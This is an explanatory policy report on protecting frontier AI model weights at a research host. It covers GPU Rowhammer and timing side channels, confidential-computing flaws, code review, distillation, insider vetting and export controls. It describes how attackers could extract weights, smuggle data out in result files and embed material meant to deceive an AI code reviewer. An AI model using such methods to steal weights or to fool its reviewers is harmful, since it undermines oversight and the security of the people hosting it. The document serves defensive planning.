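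The hardware also has weaknesses. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and accessing one row of cells very frequently can flip bits in the next row, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on a GPU, where a hostile program could corrupt another user's data. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used flipped bits to alter the tables that control which memory a program may use. An ordinary user's program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including secret keys and a language model's weights.

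The same program then took administrator control of the whole server. That step works even on a machine with a single user, so giving each researcher a separate server wouldn't by itself solve the problem.

Lin and colleagues tested a workstation card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, with its memory error correction turned off. This setting is realistic, since they found two cloud providers renting out such cards with error correction off by default. Turning it on can slow the card by up to 10 percent and uses 6 percent of its memory. They knew of no Rowhammer attack on Nvidia's main server chips, which use a different type of memory, although a notice from Nvidia suggests that several generations of its chips, including server models, may be affected. A host should leave error correction on, but Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computer memory have succeeded despite it.

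Giving each user a separate GPU in a shared server helps, but it doesn't stop every leak. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied GPUs that had no direct link but used the same server memory. A program on one GPU repeatedly timed reads of its own data. The reads slowed down when the other GPU was busy with the shared memory, so the delays revealed what the other GPU was doing, a kind of indirect leak called a side channel.

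Song and colleagues estimated the length of a neighboring model's answers almost perfectly from the delays alone (a rank correlation of 0.99). For models that give short refusals, they could also tell with up to 95.5 percent accuracy whether the model had refused a request. A spy could learn from this that the model had refused a neighbor's request, but not what the request was about.

Two cooperating programs could also send each other data through the delays, at 20 bits a second. Sending a 1 TB model at that speed would take nearly 13,000 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights would need only that key to decrypt them.

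The attack on answers failed on about a third of fresh runs, and it didn't work against one common commercial setup whose memory traffic came in short bursts. The models tested had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Placing users on separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to memory, almost eliminated the signal. Giving the weights their own server would go further, because no other user's code would run on the same machine.

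All of these attacks can work even if every researcher is honest, because a poisoned software package runs with the permissions of the researcher who uses it. In an isolated enclave, the package can't contact its author over the internet, but it can hide stolen data in a results file that a researcher then unknowingly carries out.

Suppose such a package could hide data in an eighth of every file without spoiling the results. Under RAND's suggested quota of 1 GB a month per researcher, it could smuggle out 125 MB a month, and stealing a tenth of a 1 TB model would take 67 years. If 50 researchers' programs included the package, it would take 16 months. Rounding results to fewer digits or releasing only summaries would leave less room for hidden data.

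### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing mainly defends against whoever controls the machine, such as an administrator or an intruder with administrator privileges. It keeps data encrypted in the processor's memory and on its way to the GPU. Before any weights arrive, the GPU uses a key built in at the factory to prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware, a step called attestation. The GPU then decrypts the weights, because it needs them unencrypted to calculate.

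Encryption gives little protection against a visiting researcher, because a program that studies the model's internal activity has to run inside the protected area, where the data are already decrypted.

The protection against administrators is real but hard to verify. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined Nvidia's H100, the company's first chip with this feature, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and identified six routes by which data travel between the processor and the GPU. Most bulk transfers were encrypted, but someone in control of the server could still see some command details, timing and completion signals. That person could infer what the GPU was doing and in some cases interfere with the order of its commands.

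Gu and colleagues could not check the route that carries the weights, because Nvidia keeps the software for it closed. They reason that the route must be encrypted for the system to work as intended, which is plausible but untested. They also had to test one GPU at a time, but a 1 TB model needs at least 13 H100s with 80 GB of memory each. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100's memory and the direct links between H100s are unencrypted. Nvidia's later B100 adds encryption for both.

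Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, which include the B100, still rely on the protected mode of the ordinary processor beside them to keep their memory separate and check their code. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, broke that protected mode on recent Intel server processors. They built a device for under $1,000, mostly from secondhand parts, that recorded traffic between the processor and its memory. They used it to extract the secret keys that the processor uses for attestation, and could then pass Nvidia's check while running programs with no protection.

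The attacker must open the server, attach the device, and control the server's operating system. A remote hacker can't do the first two, but a bribed technician might manage all three. Intel (2025) and AMD, whose processors had a similar weakness, regard physical attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections. AMD added in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. Confidential computing can therefore add to a machine room's physical security but can't replace it.

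### Signed code instead of live sessions

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires interpretability work to take place inside the enclave, where it bans interactive coding and unsigned programs. The AI chips themselves must check each program's signature.

The ban would make many attacks much harder. Lin and colleagues, for example, had to find weak spots in the card's memory and repeat steps until the right bit flipped. A thief can do this by trial and error in a live session, but having to submit a finished program would mean getting the whole procedure past a reviewer.

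But a signature proves only that someone approved the program, and reviewers can be wrong. They can judge each part of a program correctly and still miss what the parts do together. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", which combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. The chips they reviewed have no mechanism to stop these attacks.

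The draft suggests two remedies: the chip could run operations only in an approved order, or engineers could merge many small operations into a larger one and verify that it leaks nothing. Both suit work that repeats the same calculation millions of times, such as answering prompts. Interpretability researchers change the calculation with almost every experiment, and the draft leaves open whether either remedy is feasible for them. This is a serious gap for a research host, since interpretability is one of the main reasons to have the weights there.

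### What a review queue costs

Published figures on how long such reviews take are hard to find, but a rough estimate shows how the delays could add up. A researcher in a live session might try ten versions of a program in an afternoon. If each version waited two working days for review, the ten would take 20 working days, the entire period that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with recent Claude models, which would be enough for two versions at that rate. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests, and waiting for review would leave them even less.

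Reviewing the researchers' programs would burden the host as well. If 50 researchers each submitted one program a day and each review took half an hour, the host would need 25 hours of review a day, or at least four full-time reviewers. Requiring two people to approve each program would double the hours. The reviewers would have to understand both interpretability and hacking, and few people do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly cautions that controlled access needs continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure.

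Letting researchers test their code on a substitute first could shorten the queue considerably. When OpenMined helped outside researchers study the video platform Dailymotion, the company gave them mock data so that they could develop their code before submitting it. A center that hosts frontier weights could provide a small open model for the same purpose. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European pilot of the NNsight software in which researchers mostly used GPT-2 and a model with 8 billion weights, both free to download. Researchers can evidently do much of the work of developing a method without a frontier model.

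Rehearsal doesn't help with surprises that appear only in the large model, because each follow-up question goes back into the queue. Researchers also like working interactively. In the same pilot, 83.4 percent of participants gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to shared tools such as collaborative notebooks, in which people write and discuss code together. The SL5 draft forbids live notebooks of this kind in the enclave.

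AI reviewers could reduce the wait from days to minutes, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that submitted code may contain material designed to deceive an AI reviewer. It would be safer for people to approve a template once and let software accept small changes to it, such as a different layer number or a new set of prompts. Over time, the approved templates would cover most routine work, and human reviewers could concentrate on new methods.

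### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a host allows only prompts, a thief can copy some of the model's capabilities by training a new model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes it as an attack when the aim is to capture another company's model.

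In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of doing this. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They hid behind resellers and proxy services, and teams of developers shared subscriptions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

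The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although both first came out months before GPT-5. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. The general accusation doesn't depend on this point.

A bandwidth cap is a poor defense against distillation. A billion tokens of English text take up roughly 4 GB, which an attacker could send out in less than five days at 10 kB a second or in about a month at 1.6 kB a second. The attacker would still need chips and engineers to train a new model, and it wouldn't be an exact copy.

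A research host adds little to this danger if the developer already sells the model's answers to the public. It adds more if the model is unreleased, or if researchers can see material that the developer hides from customers. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators may need access to a model's raw reasoning and to versions without safety training. The agencies describe extracting models' reasoning as one of the more advanced distillation tactics.

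The agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This defense is unsuitable for science because a host that used it on a researcher by mistake would corrupt the study, and the researcher might never find out.

Quotas are a better fit. An evaluation with 1,000 questions, ten attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per attempt uses 20 million tokens. A monthly limit near that figure would leave room for many studies, while a lone distiller would need about four years to collect a billion tokens. Fifty accounts could together still collect a billion in a month, so the host also has to know who is behind each account.

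## Staff screening and insider risk

Quotas and code reviews restrict visiting researchers, but the center's own staff set the quotas, install the approved code and repair the machines. Several staff members could each take the weights alone, so a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit one of them than to hack the center.

### Who could take the weights alone

| Job | What the person normally controls | How that person could take the weights |
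|---|---|---|
| System administrator | Every file and program on the machines | Copy the files under another user's name, then delete the record |
| Storage or backup technician | Disks and backup tapes | Carry out a tape that holds the whole model |
| Vendor's engineer | Spare parts, firmware and remote support connections | Install altered firmware, or leave with a supposedly faulty drive |
| Security officer | Badges, cameras, alarms and logs | Let an accomplice in and remove the evidence |

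One LTO-9 backup tape, a common current type, stores 18 terabytes, enough for eleven copies of Kimi K3. An encrypted tape is useless without its key, so the person who handles the tapes should never also hold the key.

Administrators are the hardest to restrict because they need root access to do their jobs. Root access gives them control of the operating system, which enforces file permissions. They can therefore read any file, sign in as any user, stop a monitoring program or edit its records. Encrypting the stored files offers limited protection because an administrator can usually read the key or the decrypted weights from memory. If only a software setting limits outgoing data, an administrator can change that too.

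The controls that still work are those an administrator can't change through software, such as a hardware cap on outbound data or a one-way link that sends logs to another team. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest splitting secret keys between two people so that neither can use a key alone.

### From a university check to a Q clearance

American universities typically hire a commercial firm to check a new system administrator's criminal record, degrees and previous jobs, and few repeat the check later. The check can catch a fraud conviction or an invented degree, but a foreign intelligence service would choose a recruit with no convictions and real degrees.

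Most staff at open-science national laboratories work for a contractor and need a federal badge. The basic federal check includes a government questionnaire, fingerprints and a search of FBI records. The government uses it mainly to decide whether someone may enter federal buildings and use federal computers. People in more sensitive jobs go through a deeper investigation.

The Energy Department's Q clearance, which gives access to the most sensitive nuclear weapons information, requires the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire, and investigators interview them and people who know them. RAND's guide for applicants lists common concerns, including foreign contacts, drug use, police records, debts and personal relationships. According to RAND, the process starts with a conditional job offer and a sponsor, so people can't apply on their own. A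 university would need a government agency to sponsor its administrators, whereas a weapons laboratory already employs thousands of cleared people.

Investigations at this level are slow. The average case in the government's high-risk tier took 220 days in the summer of 2025, against a target of 75, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The investigation took 168 of those days. Slides in the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that Energy Department contractors received 9,265 initial decisions at the Top Secret level in 2025. The fastest 90 percent averaged 153 days in one month and 187 in another. All these figures are approximate, since congressional auditors found that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times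 was inaccurate. The government's main investigating agency charges several thousand dollars per case, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The head of the Pentagon's clearance hearings office told the same meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. Some unsuitable people presumably never apply, so the low refusal rate doesn't prove that the process is lax. But the usual grounds for concern in screening are debts, drugs and dishonesty, and a well-prepared foreign recruit might show none of them.

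The government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for new problems. The Energy Department reinvestigates someone only if it can't resolve an alert or something the person has reported. Decisions on Top Secret reinvestigations of its contractors fell from 307 in the first quarter of 2025 to 44 in the last. Across the government, continuous vetting produces about 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, a team of 20 would produce about one a year, few enough for a host to investigate each one properly.

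The council credits continuous vetting with finding problems among people in high-risk jobs three years earlier on average. This is an improvement for arrests and debts, which leave records, but a secret agreement with a foreign intelligence officer usually leaves none.

### Five private tiers

The draft SL5 standard proposes a private substitute for clearances. It would assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much the person holding it could do to the weights.

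| Tier | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept monitoring; periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also give notice of travel and accept that critical actions need two people; interviews with the person and references |
| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | Also follow special custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving; intensive monitoring on the most protected systems |

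Everyone completes a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. This gap is small given how much the jobs differ, so the extra protection at SenL-5 has to come mainly from interviews, monitoring and access rules.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the host logs what they do. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

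### What a private employer can't find out

The private questionnaire resembles the government's, but the employer is far less able to check the answers. It can't search the files of intelligence agencies or the FBI's counterintelligence records. Lying on the government form is a federal crime, while someone caught lying on an employer's form usually loses only the job.

Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs and from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, and many states restrict questions about arrests or credit. The polygraph law exempts governments, so a state university may be able to use polygraphs when a private one cannot, unless state law forbids it.

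Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and ask whether the highest level requires government help. A later working version of the rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, offers two options. The first relies on government investigators and gives the strongest assurance, but it may need a new law. The second, the SenL system, is one a company can adopt without the government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists personnel security among the main needs of a proposed national program.

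Doubts about private screening questionnaires seem justified, because they are weakest against an applicant whose history a foreign state helped prepare. RAND's experts gave such planted applicants roughly even odds of succeeding against an ordinary company, though only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed specialized in insider threats.

### Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos

Wen Ho Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, held a Q clearance and worked on programs that simulate nuclear explosions. In the 1990s the FBI suspected him of giving China the design of an American warhead but never proved it. Investigators did find that he had moved weapons programs and data from the classified part of the laboratory's network to an unclassified part, then copied them to portable tapes.

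In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling information, none of which alleged that he had passed anything to a foreign country. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case collapsed in August 2000, when an FBI agent admitted giving incorrect testimony that had made Lee look deceptive. The next month Lee pleaded guilty to one count, prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge apologized to him for the detention. Lee claimed he had thrown away the missing tapes, and investigators never found them.

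Better screening would probably not have prevented the copying. Lee had passed the government's checks and needed the files for work. The Energy Department's polygraph examiners concluded in 1998 that Lee was truthful, but FBI reviewers later disagreed. Two simple controls could have stopped the copying at the time: requiring a second person to approve moving files out of the classified network, and keeping tape drives out of reach. A cap on network traffic would have done little, because the roughly 800 megabytes of files could be transferred in less than a day even at 10 kB a second.

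The case is also a warning for insider programs, because investigators who start with a suspect, perhaps chosen partly because of ancestry, can do great harm and still not learn where the data went.

### A cleared contractor who took terabytes

Harold Martin worked for several contractors at the NSA and other agencies and held clearances up to Top Secret. Over about 20 years, he took secret documents home on paper and storage devices. Investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data in 2016, though they did not say that all of it was secret. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 and received a nine-year sentence. Prosecutors did not show that he had given the material to anyone.

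Martin evidently passed clearance investigations for two decades while taking classified material home. Bag searches at the exit or a ban on personal storage devices, if strictly enforced, would have been much more likely to catch him. In 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden gave classified files to journalists, the NSA announced a two-person rule for system administrators. Prosecutors dated Martin's offenses through August 2016, so a rule for one group of staff did not protect the agency from others.

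### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a software engineer and Chinese national, in 2019. A hiring check would have found little to worry about. According to The Wire China, Ding had a master's degree from the University of Southern California and had worked at two established American chip-design companies. Ding began stealing from Google three years later, when a young Chinese company was trying to recruit Ding.

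Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. By early 2023, Ding was also setting up an AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. Google found out about that role in late 2023, after Ding presented the company at an investor conference in Beijing, according to the indictment as described in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Security staff then watched footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December, which made it look as if Ding was in the American office.

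A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026).

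Ding therefore stole the documents, but no court finding that Ding spied for China still stands. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that defense lawyers argued Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Such a theft should worry a host more than a brilliant operation would, because Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, missed it for more than a year.

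Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have been the most direct defense. The SL5 draft's limits on second jobs and its travel notices apply from SenL-3 and SenL-4, but both depend on honest reporting, and Ding hid the job and the trip. The draft's mantraps would have helped with the badge, because they require more than one proof of identity. A bandwidth cap designed to stop the theft of terabytes of weights would not have stopped the theft of 2,000 pages, which could be uploaded in minutes.

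Punishment is a weak substitute for these controls. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files that included missile-detection technology, received 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department. A state could offer a recruit enough money, or safety abroad, to outweigh the risk of such a sentence.

Hosts should also cut off a custodian's access before the meeting to fire them. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* describes how the federal contractor Opexus met with two brothers to fire them while their accounts still worked. Minutes into the meeting, one of them deleted an estimated 33 to 96 federal databases.

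### How many custodians a host can afford

Strict monitoring may drive away people a center needs. Administrators with experience of large AI systems can find work at companies that don't ask about their foreign friends. The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting, though it has no figures. Scientists have objected to much lighter checks. In 2007, 28 employees of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, sued over the basic federal background check. The Supreme Court ruled for NASA in 2011.

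Defenders of strict vetting can reply that only a few custodians need its top tier. Keeping two people in the protected area around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or nine people on 40-hour weeks. To cover holidays and illness, a center would need about a dozen. It could pay them well and let everyone else work under ordinary rules.

This works for running the machines, but visiting researchers also have to work inside the protected area, where anyone without SenL-5 status needs an escort. If one escort could watch five researchers, 50 researchers would need ten escorts on each shift. The later working version mentions unescorted access only for the weight enclaves, so less thoroughly vetted staff might be allowed to supervise a room of terminals.

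Each extra custodian is also another person a foreign service could recruit. Suppose the service has a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of recruiting any one custodian while the model matters. With 12 custodians, it has an 11 percent chance of recruiting at least one and a 0.6 percent chance of recruiting at least two. With 22 custodians, those chances rise to 20 percent and 2 percent.

A two-person rule therefore helps far more than a modest improvement in screening, provided that the second person is independent. A recruited custodian could tell the foreign intelligence service which colleague has money troubles, or could wait for a shift with a partner who doesn't pay attention. The partner also has to understand the work, because someone who can't read the commands on the screen won't notice when an administrator copies the weights.

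## Foreign researchers, export rules and the China Initiative

Employers and clearance investigators assess people individually, but US export law and the entry rules at some national laboratories classify them by citizenship. At a center that hosts frontier weights, such rules could determine who may run the machine and who may study the model.

### Foreign nationals in American research

Students on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, according to the NSF. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those at American institutions, 38 percent had a first degree from China and 37 percent from the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, since many of these researchers have presumably become permanent residents or citizens.

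The Senate Intelligence Committee found that more than 8,000 of the roughly 40,000 foreigners with access to Energy Department laboratories in fiscal year 2023 were citizens of China or Russia. Ambrose (2024) notes in *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* that many presumably came for the scientific user facilities, which the department has long opened to outsiders. These facilities include the department's unclassified supercomputers.

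More recent figures cover China alone. *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) includes a letter that cites department data for fiscal year 2025: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The two sets of figures count different things, so they don't show a trend, and neither includes the number of people who used a supercomputer.

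### How showing something becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, under which a professor can export technology without leaving the laboratory. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the rule on deemed exports, which works in four steps:

1. The technology must be under control. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and it can also impose a license requirement on a particular company by letter. Published information is outside the regulations.
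2. Someone must release the technology, for example by letting another person inspect it closely enough to learn what it contains. BIS has said that a brief glimpse isn't necessarily a release, and that merely potential access isn't one.
3. The recipient must be a foreign person, which excludes US citizens and permanent residents. A Chinese citizen with a green card counts as a US person.
4. The release then counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If sending the technology there requires a license, so does showing it to the recipient.

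BIS consults other departments about license applications, and a presidential order allows 90 days for the process. A doctoral student could wait that long, but a visiting evaluator with 20 business days could not.

In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence. The data fell under a law on military technology that is stricter than the general export rules, but both limit showing data to foreigners in similar ways.

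Most university research avoids export rules through the fundamental research exemption. The exemption covers information that arises from research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Sponsors may check a paper for their own confidential information before publication, but the exemption is lost if they can suppress the findings.

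The exemption covers research results, but not controlled technology that someone supplies for use in the research. A developer's closed weights are such an input, and nobody intends to publish them.

### Model weights under US export rules

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in its rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the new entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule exempted open models and, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, closed models less powerful than the best open ones. This cutoff was sensible, since an attacker has little reason to steal weights weaker than those it can download.

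| Date | What happened | Position of closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the rule | On the control list above 10²⁶ operations |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it won't enforce the rule | Still on the list, without enforcement |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce sends Anthropic a letter about two models | Any foreign person's access to those models needs a license |
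| June 26, 2026 | A second letter exempts Anthropic's foreign staff and some partners | The exemption covers Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 |
| June 30, 2026 | Commerce withdraws the controls | No special limit on the two models |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS formally repeals most of the 2025 rule | No entry for weights on the list |

*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that Commerce had suspended enforcement of the rule but that it remained legally in effect. Many people had been treating it as dead since May 2025, a year earlier. The law firm Pillsbury warned that exporters still faced some legal risk because the government has five years to bring a case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) later formally repealed the rule,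 stating that it "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the repeal removed entry 4E091.

The letters of June 2026 are a better guide to what a host might face. Commerce had learned of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and feared that foreigners would use the model for hacking, so it required a license for access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its customers by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, and they stayed offline for 18 days.

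Commerce has often used such letters to block chip sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

The legal basis was doubtful for ordinary customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009 to 2014, under which remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. But a research host would have a weaker defense than Anthropic had, because the access to weights that makes it useful is also the easiest for Commerce to restrict. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the weights "the cleanest fit"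 for export controls, and Harvard Law Review describes access to weights as probably a release.

The government may also set conditions informally. In August 2026 it reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of certain frontier models but kept the text private. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

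### A Chinese doctoral student at a host university

Suppose an American university hosts a new closed model, and a Chinese doctoral student on a visa wants to study how the model represents false statements. As of December 2026, no entry on the control list covers the weights themselves, so the university would ordinarily not need a license, even if the student opened the files directly. It would still have to check for forbidden uses, such as work for Chinese military intelligence, and the developer's contract might be stricter than the law.

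If Commerce sent a letter like the one of June 2026 naming this model, the effect would depend partly on how the student uses the model.

| The student's access | Is it a release of the weights? | Under a letter like that of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and reads answers | Probably not, judging by BIS's earlier opinions | Stops, unless a court disagrees with Commerce |
| Submits programs that run beside the weights and takes home small results | Unclear, because the program reads the weights but the student doesn't | Stops |
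| Opens the weight files in a free session | Probably | Stops, with little room for a legal challenge |

The June letter applied to foreign persons from every country, so a French postdoctoral researcher and an Indian system administrator would lose access too. If several of a host's dozen or so custodians were foreign nationals, the host might have to shut the enclave the same evening. It would also need to know everyone's citizenship in advance. Federated sign-in confirms a visiting researcher's identity but usually not their nationality, so the host would have to ask for it when opening an account.

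The fundamental research exemption would normally let the student publish a thesis on the model's behavior and discuss the findings with anyone, but it would not restore the student's access.

Under the deemed-export rule, BIS does not treat potential access as a release. An administrator who could copy the weights but never opens them has only potential access, so a center could comply fully with the rule and still leave its weights exposed to its own staff.

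Britain and the EU mostly treat technology as exported only when it leaves their territory, which includes making files available online to someone abroad. Both exempt basic scientific research and public information, and both have narrower rules on helping people with weapons of mass destruction. Britain also screens many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects before they arrive, through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other countries don't need this approval. A host institution in Britain would therefore deal with a researcher's nationality mainly at the visa stage.

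### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a large Justice Department campaign against Chinese theft of research. Its targets were hackers, trade-secret thieves and "non-traditional collectors", including researchers who took technology from universities and laboratories. The department said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that about 60 percent of its trade-secret cases had some link to China.

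The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers ordinary trade-secret theft. Nearly a third were "research integrity" cases, in which prosecutors usually accused an academic of hiding a Chinese job or grant from a university or federal agency. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then, though some cases were still open and many of the accused were abroad.

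Some of the convictions were for serious spying. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation by inviting one of its engineers to give a talk in China. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Ron Rockwell Hansen, a former American intelligence officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to trying to pass defense secrets to China and received 10 years.

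Prosecutors fared much worse in the cases against academics. Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian who taught engineering at the University of Tennessee, went on trial in 2021 on charges of concealing a part-time post in Beijing from NASA, which is barred from funding joint projects with China. An FBI agent admitted in court to using false information about Hu, whom the FBI had followed for nearly two years. The jury could not agree, and the judge then acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he intended to defraud NASA.

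Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021 for allegedly omitting ties to China from an Energy Department grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after department officials told them that the application had not required him to disclose those ties. A jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about Chinese funding and of tax offenses. None of Hu, Chen or Lieber was charged with stealing secrets.

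Matthew Olsen, who headed the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said that genuine security concerns had motivated the prosecutions and that a review had found no bias. But he also said that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China. He replaced the initiative with a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

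Prosecutions for actual theft continued, as Linwei Ding's case shows. The House of Representatives nevertheless passed a bill in September 2024 to create a similar "CCP Initiative", but the Senate did not take up the bill. In 2025 House appropriators again called for reviving the original program.

### Scientists who left or avoided grants

Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. The survey had no comparable results from before the China Initiative began in 2018, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. It also followed two years of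 pandemic hostility toward Asian Americans, so the initiative was probably only one cause.

Researchers at Stanford University used changes of address in published papers to trace nearly 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by 75 percent after 2018, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. China was also spending more on science in these years, and pandemic travel rules disrupted many careers, so prosecutions can't account for all of the increase.

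Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues used a stronger design to study a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health, which investigated grant holders with undisclosed foreign ties. More than 100 scientists lost their jobs. The study compared American life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China with those who had collaborated with researchers in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the output of scientists with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the others, especially when weighted by citations. Because both groups worked internationally, a general disruption to foreign collaboration is less likely to explain the decline.

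### Access to the national laboratories

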